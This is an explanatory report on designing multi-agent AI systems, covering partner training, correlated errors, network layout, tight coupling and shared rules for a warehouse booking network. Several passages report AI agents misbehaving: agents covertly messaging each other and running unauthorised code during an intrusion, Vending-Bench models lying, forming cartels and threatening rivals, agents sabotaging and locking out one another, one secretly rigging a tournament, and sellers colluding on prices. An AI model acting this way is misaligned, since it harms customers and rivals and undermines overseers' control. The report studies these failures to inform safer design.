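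This mechanism is a concern for designers because cooperation arises from each agent's ability to exploit the other, so it depends on both being about equally good at exploitation. The frozen agent adapted to its partner but did not push back, and the other agent exploited it. A supplier's scheduling agent trained this way might cooperate with equally capable agents but exploit a small retailer's simpler one, and a summary of total savings would not reveal this.

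### Disturbances other than new partners

An agent may also have to deal with a familiar partner that has bad information or acts erratically. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examined this with simulated robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids. The researchers trained 3,060 teams, using 34 configurations of their learning methods on 18 tasks with 5 random seeds each. They tested every team undisturbed, under each of 13 kinds of disturbance, and again after each disturbance had ended, in 82,620 experiments.

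Six of the thirteen disturbances falsified what agents observed, and six altered their actions. In each group, the interference was random, chosen at each step to do the most harm, or produced by an adversary trained to do harm. It affected either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly. The thirteenth disturbance varied physical conditions such as mass and speed, and its result was the worst outcome across those conditions.

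Teams that were robust to one kind of disturbance were not reliably robust to another. Teams that coped with corrupted actions could still fail when observations were wrong, and teams that tolerated slight noise across all agents could fail when a single agent was badly affected. Teams trained with one learning method coped better with corrupted actions, which the researchers attribute to the noise the method adds to agents' actions throughout training. High scores in undisturbed conditions predicted robustness to mild disturbances well, but became less predictive as disturbances grew more severe.

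None of these experiments introduced a new partner, so they cannot show how the teams would work with one. They do suggest that a scheduling agent trained with many kinds of partner may still fail when the shared calendar shows the wrong time. The operator would need to prepare the agent for that fault separately.

### Whether an agent could cooperate with any reasonable partner

An agent can train with only a sample of the partners it might later work with, so it would be useful if it could cooperate with any partner that meets some minimum standard of good sense. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) defines such a standard for two agents that play the same game repeatedly.

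An agent must first be consistent, meaning that after many rounds its average payoff is nearly as good as that of the best single move, given the moves its partner actually made. The shortfall is again called regret, though it is now measured against moves instead of designs. Two consistent agents can still settle on a poor outcome. If each earns 2 when both choose *a*, 1 when both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise, they can settle on *b* for good. An agent must therefore also be compatible with at least some partners, even if only copies of itself, meaning that together they do about as well as in an efficient equilibrium of the game.

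Loftin and colleagues prove that agents can meet both requirements. Their agent starts by following a convention, such as "always choose *a*". If the partner does not cooperate and the agent's regret reaches a threshold, the agent switches permanently to an ordinary learning rule.

They then ask whether one agent could cooperate with every agent that meets the standard, and describe a family of agents that makes this much harder. Each member of the family opens with the same secret sequence of moves. If its partner fails to produce the sequence, the member plays an arbitrary consistent strategy from then on. With two possible moves and a ten-move code, a stranger guessing at random has one chance in 1,024 of producing it. These agents meet the standard because they are consistent and compatible with one another. To cooperate with all such families, an agent would have to cooperate with every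 consistent agent.

This does not prove that a universal partner is impossible. A consistent agent eventually gives a good reply to a fixed strategy, so a patient stranger could get one by continuing to choose *a*. But persistence can also get an agent the outcome it prefers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a course for researchers, uses the example of two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If one always goes to hear Stravinsky, the other is never rewarded for choosing Bach and learns to choose Stravinsky too.

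The standard also leaves out the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the payoff table above, defecting earns 1 more in every round if the partner's moves are held fixed, so two agents that cooperated throughout would each have a regret of 1 per round, and neither would be consistent. Compatibility doesn't help, since it refers to equilibria of a single round, and the only one is mutual defection. The theory therefore applies to firms that need a common way of booking bays, but not to firms that are tempted to double book. In either case, "cooperates with any reasonable partner" is too vague for a contract, and the operator has to specify which partners are meant.

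### Side effects of training for partners

Developers of commercial models reported in 2026 that training for one kind of partner can worsen behaviour with another. One case involves subagent training, in which agents learn to carry out parts of a larger task under another agent's direction. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to work separately had left messages for one another in an internal software store and shared their findings. OpenAI believes this communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Agents also adopted one another's goals. One held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but ran it after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to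 take part.

Anderson (2026) concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that strong deference to a group makes large-scale collusion more likely. The cause of this behaviour is less certain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that agents may seek help from others either because subagent training instilled the habit or because help is useful for finishing a task. Changing the training might remove the habit, but if seeking help is useful, any capable agent that gets stuck could rediscover it. OpenAI is now building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

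Teaching distrust has its own risks. Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending business, and in its Arena version several models compete. According to Anderson, Claude models in the Arena lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), the report published with that model, traces misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, partly to training its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, which did not repeat this misconduct in Vending-Bench but was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals.

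Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model showed none of the deception or power-seeking of earlier models but still joined price cartels, though less often. Anderson therefore goes too far in writing that the bad behaviours disappeared. The comparison also cannot show how much one part of training contributed, because successive models differ in many other ways. Still, a retailer choosing between two such models would have to accept either an agent that suppliers can cheat or one that may cheat suppliers.

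Anderson also expects a problem if developers reward each agent for its apparent contribution to a group's work, because agents could then gain by claiming credit for others' work or by hiding their own so that nobody else can claim it. Anderson infers this from the incentives rather than from a reported case.

### Choosing partners, limits on adaptation and checks for overfitting

Training with more partners does not necessarily make an agent better at cooperating with strangers. Hu and colleagues trained a whole population of Hanabi players together, but separately trained agents still scored poorly with each other. In OvercookedV2, agents trained with a small population scored below self-play agents even with familiar partners. A population that learns together can settle on a common convention that is as unfamiliar to outsiders as one developed by a pair.

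It seems important to include partners that will not adapt to the agent's habits, such as the fixed strategies in Weis and colleagues' pool. For a scheduling agent, a developer could combine agents built on other companies' models with simple booking programs, some that return favours and some that never do. Partners that the agent can only exploit or endure should not make up most of the pool, because worst-case training taught agents to defect. The agent should usually have to find out for itself what kind of partner it has. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course includes a question about what might go wrong if an agent is always told during training which entities around it are agents, and the failure of the labelled version in Weis and colleagues' experiment is one answer. A firm that cannot retrain a commercial model can use the same set of partners to choose between models and prompts.

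Agents need to adapt to unfamiliar partners to some extent. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that LLM agents coordinate badly when one uses more layers of reasoning about its partner ("I think that you think that I will wait") than the partner uses about it. The paper proposes agents that adjust the number of layers to their partner as they interact. But an agent that adapts to everything can be extorted or persuaded to adopt another agent's goals. One sensible limit is to let a scheduling agent learn when a partner's lorries usually arrive and how the partner words its requests, but not let any partner change the agent's task, permissions or spending limit. Loftin and colleagues' threshold suggests another limit: the agent stops following an arrangement once its losses reach a set amount. Agents that keep what they learn from week to week also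 need to be rechecked.

Overfitting here means that an agent has adapted too closely to the partners it trained with. Cross-play, the pairing of separately trained agents, can reveal it. Suppose a developer trains the same scheduling agent five times from scratch. This gives 5 pairings of a version with itself and 20 pairings of different versions, counting each role separately. If the yard clears by noon in 95% of trials when versions are paired with themselves and 60% when they are paired with each other, each version is probably relying on conventions the others don't share.

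A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is weaker evidence. In Hanabi, the self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed, but 9.15 with people. Cross-play partners should therefore differ in model, prompt and developer, and some should be kept out of training. Repeating the checks during training also helps. In the robustness study, teams' ability to withstand and recover from disturbances kept changing after their ordinary scores had levelled off, and the last version was often not the best. A developer can save several versions during training, test each with unfamiliar partners and keep the one that does best.

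## Arranging the group so that one error does not spread

Training and selection make each agent less likely to fail. How far a failure spreads depends on how many agents there are, how alike they are, which of them exchange messages, and how quickly one agent's action forces another to act. The warehouse operator cannot choose the other firms' agents, but it decides what the shared calendar shows and how fast bookings take effect. Every firm also decides how many agents check its own orders.

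### Correlated failure

Suppose a retailer has five agents check every large order and follows the majority. Each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that three or more are wrong at once is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. Now suppose that in 2% of cases something misleads all five together, such as a catalogue that lists pallets as boxes. For each agent's overall error rate to stay at 10%, its rate in the other 98% of cases must be 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%. The formula then gives a majority error of 0.48% in those cases, and the total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0048, or about 2.5%. The group is wrong almost three times as often, although no agent has become worse and a test of single agents would show no change.

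| Agents voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, all err together in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 2.0% |

Adding agents removes only the independent errors, so the last column never falls below 2%, however many are added. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote is nearly certain to be right if the group is large enough, each voter is right more often than not, and the votes are independent. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a 1992 proof by Ladha that positive correlation between votes weakens the theorem.

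Some designs simply assume that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats repeated calls to a model as independent if each call uses a different random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested two AI judges that differed more than this, because they came from the same base model but were trained with different seeds. Their errors still had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and the second judge added only about a tenth of what an independent one would have. Between different models, the average correlation was 0.24. The retailer's example is milder than either case, with a correlation of about 0.18.

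Copies of one model in the same situation can behave almost as a single agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which 30 agents came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them gave the same name, "mvp-game-loop", to a branch they created (a separate line of work on the code). In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

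Identical behaviour towards a scarce resource does harm, unlike identical titles. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with small programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

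### Mixing models, prompts and information

Using models from several developers prevents shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. The models are old now, and the trend suggests that newer ones may share more errors.

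Shared errors can make a group's majority vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions, and their majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so voting could not recover all of these correct answers.

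Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, separated the effects of two ways of making agents differ. Groups of 2 to 16 agents voted on questions from seven tests. The agents in a group were identical, had different personas in their prompts ("You are a careful logician"), ran on three different models, or differed in both persona and model.

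| Group | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any group size |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Both | 2 | 76.9% |

These were small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The figure for identical agents is an average over the three models, so the table doesn't show that a mixture beats the best of them.

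Mixed prompts are the easiest option, but they can change how agents word their answers more than which errors they make. On one science test, different personas increased the variety of the voting agents' written reasoning three times as much as different models did. But personas raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for different models. *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (2026) suggests that this may be because prompts alone vary outputs around errors the agents share. Mixed prompts can also make coordination slightly harder, since assigned roles alone sped up the drift on one question in Shimao and colleagues' policy committees.

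Mixed models take more work to coordinate, and on the same question they sped up the drift more than roles did. Agents from different developers may also follow different conventions, as in the cat and dog game, and someone has to test and update each model separately. But a mixed group may cope better when agents fail. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) found that such groups compensated for failed agents without being told to.

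A developer's name is a poor guide to which models to combine. *When Agents Disagree* found that errors were more strongly correlated within model families than across them, but in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes. The best results in that study came from pairing a model that was less likely to reach a decision with one that was more likely to. Whether models' scores move together also depends on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the scores of a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model rose and fell together on a route-planning task but tended to move in opposite directions on a task about molecules.

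Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measure that would identify good combinations of models in advance. They compressed the responses of 38 models in pairs, because texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together, and corrected for character frequency. The rate of shared wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different. Differences in meaning between the responses predicted almost none of the shared errors. The compression measure's overall association with shared errors was modest, so a firm with a few hundred past orders would probably learn more by giving them to each candidate model and counting the mistakes the models share.

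Even very different models will all fail if they read the same false record. Giving them different sources addresses this. For example, one agent could read the calendar, another the gate camera and a third the lorries' position reports, so that a wrong calendar entry would show up as a disagreement. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that giving agents separate evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence.

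The drawback of giving agents different information is that none of them can see the whole situation. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) models this by dividing ten passages among ten agents, with only two passages relevant to the question. No agent knows what the others hold, so they must first find out whom to ask. Anthropic's experiments on trust found that agents may also ignore a fact that only one of them knows. The group therefore needs somebody, or a fixed procedure, to collect the reports and settle disagreements.

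### How many agents and which links

Adding agents adds messages, and a single agent sometimes does better than a group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, a group under a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which every step depended on the one before, all four kinds of group did 39% to 70% worse. Groups also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

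The group's layout affected both coordination overhead and errors. Relative to a single agent, the overhead was 58% for independent agents, 285% for a centrally coordinated group, and 515% for a group with both a coordinator and direct contact between members. By a measure that counts the extra work caused by coordination failures, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones 4.4 times. The difference in completed tasks was far smaller, with groups failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. A coordinator that checks work is useful, but the error amplification figures greatly overstate how much it helps.

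Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied what happens when agents fail at random. Each agent answers a question, reads its neighbours' answers and revises its own over two more rounds, and then the group votes. In every round, each agent has a probability p of giving a random answer instead. If F(p) is the group's accuracy at that failure rate, its resilience is

R = (1/F(0)) × ∫ F(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

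A group whose accuracy fell in a straight line from 80% to 20% would average 50% and score 50/80, or 0.625. The score measures robustness in the sense used for the warehouses, because nothing in the system changes or recovers. In 30 randomly drawn networks, the score generally rose with the numbers of agents and links.

Zhou and colleagues also developed a method for finding better agent networks of a given size. Testing a single network can take hours, so they trained a small neural network to predict, from the layout and the question, whether a group would answer correctly at each of five failure rates. Its predictions were right 86% of the time, and they used them as the reward for training an LLM to propose layouts. Once the layout was settled, another LLM rewrote each agent's prompt using cases in which neighbours had corrected or misled that agent. The table shows resilience on a set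 of hard mathematics problems.

| Agents | Links | ResMAS | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.813 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.806 | 0.786 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.849 | 0.841 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.853 | 0.846 |

The gains over other methods are small. In these optimised networks, doubling the number of agents helped more than tripling the links. With ten agents, tripling the links slightly lowered the score. In the one layout Zhou and colleagues show, every agent has the same number of links, so there is no hub whose failure would reach everyone.

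Random failures are about the easiest kind to survive, because random answers rarely agree and the other agents can outvote them. All the agents in the main tests also ran on one model. Dividing by F(0) removes from the resilience score any mistakes the agents share when none has failed, so a group could score well even if its agents confidently agree on wrong answers.

A specific false claim behaves differently, because every agent that accepts it passes on the same error. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapted a model from epidemiology. If each agent has k links, each link passes a claim on τ times on average, and a recipient adopts it with probability q, then one agent that holds the claim convinces about

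R = q × τ × k

others. The claim tends to spread if R is above 1 and to die out if it is below. But agents also need links in order to check their answers. In an example with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, R stays below 1 for up to 24 links, so anything from 16 to 24 satisfies both requirements. With q = 2/3 the limit is 12 links, and no such network can be both accurate and safe. The minimum of 16 assumes independent errors, so correlated agents would need more neighbours or could never reach the target.

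Niu and colleagues also show how to avoid part of this conflict. If each sender divides a fixed number of messages among its recipients, adding links weakens each one, and R no longer depends on k. Limiting how much an agent can broadcast may therefore be better than limiting whom it may contact.

An experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3 tested how the number of links between agents affects the spread of one planted falsehood. On average, 0.67 neighbours accepted it when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, which is a third of the neighbours in each case. That share followed from the design, because each agent saw a reliability rating for its own source and for the claim, and always followed the higher one. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, but it can't show how readily agents believe one another in ordinary work.

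Layouts with hubs or very many links are the riskiest for this kind of error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors quickly saturated such networks and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. In many systems, the largest hub is the input that every agent reads. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of group answering questions that require several documents. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when the error was in one agent's input, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the input shared by all agents. One fully connected group's accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

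So the warehouse operator should check the calendar before considering who messages whom. A firm can also put its checks where they matter most. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent passes errors on and used the results to choose one agent to receive supporting documents. This raised accuracy by 19 points on average, with 16% more text processed. On two of the three models, it worked about as well as giving documents to every agent.

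### Tight coupling

An error can also spread through actions, even if the agents never exchange a false message. For example, a late lorry might automatically cancel a repair, which automatically closes a conveyor. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly and rigidly for anyone to intervene. His leading case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open, a control-room light suggested that it had closed, and the operators reduced the cooling water that the reactor needed.

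Perrow called accidents "normal", meaning inherent in the system rather than frequent, only where the system is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a timetable error can wait until tomorrow, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts that can interact in new ways. Agents that different firms build and change form a complex system almost by definition, and software removes the delays that used to separate their actions. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, which reports on a study from the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, lists strong coupling and shared resources among the recurring sources of risk.

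The theory suggests loosening the connections. Slack is spare capacity, such as two bays that nobody may book in advance. A buffer separates one step from the next, so with a day's stock on the shelves, a purchasing agent's mistake at nine o'clock doesn't leave a shelf empty at ten. A rate limit restricts how often an agent may act. If Anthropic's job system had accepted only one request every ten seconds from each program, the same programs would have sent about 8,000 requests instead of 2.4 million. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on good practice, but unlike a limit in the booking system, that depends on the agents' willingness to cooperate.

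Separable modules are parts that can fail or change without disturbing the rest. Programmers usually achieve this with interface contracts, which fix what one part may send to another. *Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that contracts also create dependencies, because everyone who uses one has to keep up with changes to it. LLM agents can instead form connections in ordinary language while they run, and the paper proposes designing for that flexibility. Fixed contracts still have an advantage in containing errors, because even a wrong message can't persuade another agent to change its task if it can hold only a lorry number, a bay and a time.

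Agents can avoid conflicting changes by working on separate files, as some did in Anthropic's software-building swarms. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, each agent on its own virtual machine, with a shared forum and code repository. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned most of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because the typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared files with a high rate of accepted changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. A high acceptance rate therefore does not prove that agents can work together, since they may have divided up the work.

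Dividing the work suits some jobs, such as searching for security flaws, where one agent's oversight does not damage another's work, whereas the parts of a game must fit together. In the same study, 45 agents that shared a forum searched open-source programs for security flaws. In the code that a set of isolated agents had also searched, the two methods found flaws at a similar cost. With Mythos Preview, the group with the forum found 266 flaws in all. The isolated agents found 21, including nine that the larger search had missed.

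The main objection to Perrow is that some complex, tightly coupled organisations have run safely for decades. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company with a nuclear plant. They credited the good safety records to constant training, several people checking the same operation, open reporting of small mistakes, and letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. On this view, accidents depend on how people run a system as well as on its structure.

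In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both positions against the history of American nuclear weapons, which had seemed to support the Berkeley researchers. He found a long series of near-accidents and concluded that the safety record owed more to luck than it appeared to. Neither position is easy to refute, because Perrow predicted that accidents would happen but not how often. Still, the safe organisations show that structure alone doesn't determine how safe an organisation is.

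The warehouse network has few of their advantages. The nine firms have no common command, some have reasons to hide their mistakes, and an agent that has behaved well for a year may be gone the next day. Several agents checking the same operation are also less useful than several people if the agents run on similar models. Loosening the coupling is the safer choice wherever it causes only a few empty bays or a short delay. This is harder for a cold room full of medicines, because the stock spoils within hours. The operator can instead reduce complexity there by giving the room its own power supply and repair contract and keeping its bookings out of the trade in slots.

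## Setting shared rules for agents with different goals

Spare slots and slower bookings limit the damage when agents get in each other's way, but the nine firms also need rules to settle which agent yields. A good rule specifies what happens after an event that everyone can check, whatever caused it, so it works without a forecast of what the agents will do. Suppose a bay slot returns to the common pool if no lorry has arrived after 15 minutes, and the firm that booked it pays a fee. The outcome is the same whether the lorry broke down, the agent misread the calendar or the supplier double-booked on purpose. The operator can apply the rule with a gate camera and a price list, without working out why the supplier's agent acted as it did. Firms will sometimes pay for bad luck, but the fee is small and they know it in advance.

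Relying on the agents' goodwill instead would be risky. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, and all six defected throughout when nothing was added to the game. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three small models wrote strategies, some meant to favour the group and others the agent's own user. The study then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In games with 64 players, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs ended up low.

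In one of their games, each contribution doubled in value and all players shared the result equally, so contributors got back less in larger groups. Someone who contributed 1 got back 2/4, or 0.5, in a group of four, but only 2/64, or about 0.03, in a group of 64. Players saw only how many others had cooperated, so nobody could single out a free-rider.

By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues found that selection for high payoffs made cooperation more common once they added rules such as binding payments between players. The two studies used different games and models, but together they suggest that competition between agents can support or destroy cooperation, depending on the rules.

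### Three agents and one codebase

In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible orders. Each had four hours to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

Every agent was following a legitimate instruction, but with every model tested, the agents soon mistook the others' changes for deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own by shutting down rival programs, blocking accounts and disguising their code as somebody else's.

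Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how they ended: by force if an agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one gave up, and in truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview settled within two hours. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of the study, Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces.

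Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% suggests, because in some runs one agent first won by force and only later reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force sooner. In many of the truces, agents left each other notes of apology, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in.

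In several episodes, agents running on Mythos 5 invented their own rule. They held a tournament to see which language made the program run best and agreed that the winner would take over the codebase. But the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and took care to hide this from the others. It won, and the other two conceded gracefully.

The tournament ended the fighting, but the losing agents had abandoned their users' instructions without permission, and a contestant had helped choose the test. Both problems are easier to avoid if people set the procedure before a conflict starts, when nobody knows who it will favour. It would also help if no agent had permission to lock out another, since force would then be much harder to use.

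### Collusion with and without private messages

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and instructed each one to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this kind of market undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still colluded after Anthropic removed every direct channel, matching prices to the penny through a public board that listed everyone's offers. Sellers that can see a rival's price cut can match it at once, so a cut wins few customers and every seller has a reason to keep prices high.

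So a ban on private messages may remove the evidence of collusion without ending it. Sealed bids would be a better rule for the rival repair agents in the warehouse network, with the operator publishing prices only weeks later. Even then, an agent that loses a job can guess that its one competitor undercut it, so the operator would also want to add a third bidder or set a maximum price.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends watching the whole market for prices that move together. It adds that the shared agreement must require firms to monitor their agents, because firms profit from collusion at their customers' expense.

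### Facts that only one agent knows

The third experiment tested whether agents could pool what they knew. Groups of four discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, in decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property. The facts they all shared pointed to the worse option, but each agent held private facts that together favoured the better one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option by majority about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, less often than if they had tossed a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

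Another of Anthropic's tests shows the danger of making agents trust a lone dissenter more. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts whose information partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might lie. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed right about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. More trust would help the groups that ignored a true fact but harm the agent that believed a false one, and more suspicion would do the reverse.

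Rules can avoid this trade-off by making trust depend on something other than an agent's general willingness to believe. Suppose that over a year the warehouse agents receive 100 warnings in which one agent contradicts all the others, such as "the floor of bay three is cracked". If 60 of the warnings are true, agents that ignore them all are wrong 60 times, and agents that believe them all are wrong 40 times. Now suppose agents act on a warning only if it comes with a photograph from the operator's cameras, and that nine in ten true warnings have one, compared with one in ten false warnings. The agents then miss 6 true warnings and accept 4 false ones, for a total of 10 mistakes.

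If only 10 of the 100 warnings are true, believing every warning causes 90 mistakes. The photograph rule still causes 10, because it misses 1 true warning and accepts 9 false ones. The operator cannot forecast how many agents will lie, but that number does not affect the rule's error rate, which depends on how hard the evidence is to fake.

Human institutions make trust conditional in similar ways. Courts give less weight to testimony from people with a stake in the case but protect a lone witness, and people who lie risk their reputations. Anthropic points out that agents begin with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", so designers have to provide equivalents.

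### Identity and reputation

A fee for an empty slot works only if the operator knows whom to charge. An identity system has to tie every agent to a person or firm that answers for it, and other parties must be able to check the link. Shared logins undermine this because the records no longer show which agent acted. Unrestricted creation of new identities does too, because an agent that has cheated can return under another name. Reid and colleagues recount that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of almost 90 agents each. One owner may have good reasons to run many agents, but any system that counts each agent as an independent participant will greatly overestimate how many it has.

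Verifying an agent's identity also does not show that its authority is current. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it closes a deal above $10,000. The remedy is to check the agent's authority again when it commits to a deal.

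Reputation builds on identity by letting agents respond to how a partner treated others. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners kept changing, as they normally do in a large market. Reputation can replace direct experience only if agents see enough of a partner's history and expect to need a good record later.

The record of an agent's past behavior should also show the behavior it was responding to. Suppose supplier B's agent refuses to swap slots with supplier A's because A's agent double-booked last week. If the record shows only the refusal, B looks uncooperative and has a reason to stop punishing cheats. The record should be kept under the firm's name and show when the firm replaced its agent.

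Reputation fails when agents can manufacture it, for example when one agent registers many identities that praise one another and so appears to strangers to have many satisfied partners. Reid and colleagues also warn that LLMs give praise too much weight when they summarise reports about others, and that agents with good reputations attract more business and therefore more praise, whatever their quality. Reid and colleagues know of no reputation system in use that both resists fake identities and encourages negative reports.

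### Binding agreements

Many useful deals require one party to pay now and trust the other to deliver later. The other party may exploit this, a risk economists call the hold-up problem. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) studies the problem with LLM agents in a board game. Two players, Red and Blue, move across a grid of red and blue squares and use up a chip of the matching colour for each step. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip left, or nothing if it doesn't reach the goal.

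On some boards, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs at least one red chip. If Red's route is as short as possible, Red scores 70 without helping and Blue scores 0. If Red covers one of Blue's steps, Red drops to 65 and Blue rises to 75, so Red has no reason to help. Blue could promise Red 20 points on arrival. Red would then finish with 85 and Blue with 55, which is better for both than no deal. But after arriving, Blue would gain by keeping the points, so Red should not believe the promise unless something enforces it.

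Wyse and colleagues tested three kinds of contract that the agents negotiated themselves. The first transferred points automatically when a player reached the goal, as in this example. The second was a structured list of the squares each player would pay for, and a player that could not pay when required lost its whole score. In the third, the agents' conversation was the contract, and a separate model read it before each move to judge whether the agreement covered that move. Contracts could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did. But each agent played only against a copy of itself, so the result may not apply to different agents from two firms.

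How a contract can fail depends on whether it is written in code or ordinary language. Code runs the same way every time but covers only the cases someone wrote down. Ordinary language can cover unexpected cases, but a judge then has to decide what it means. The judge in these games was highly accurate, though agents in a loading yard can disagree in many more ways than agents playing on a small board.

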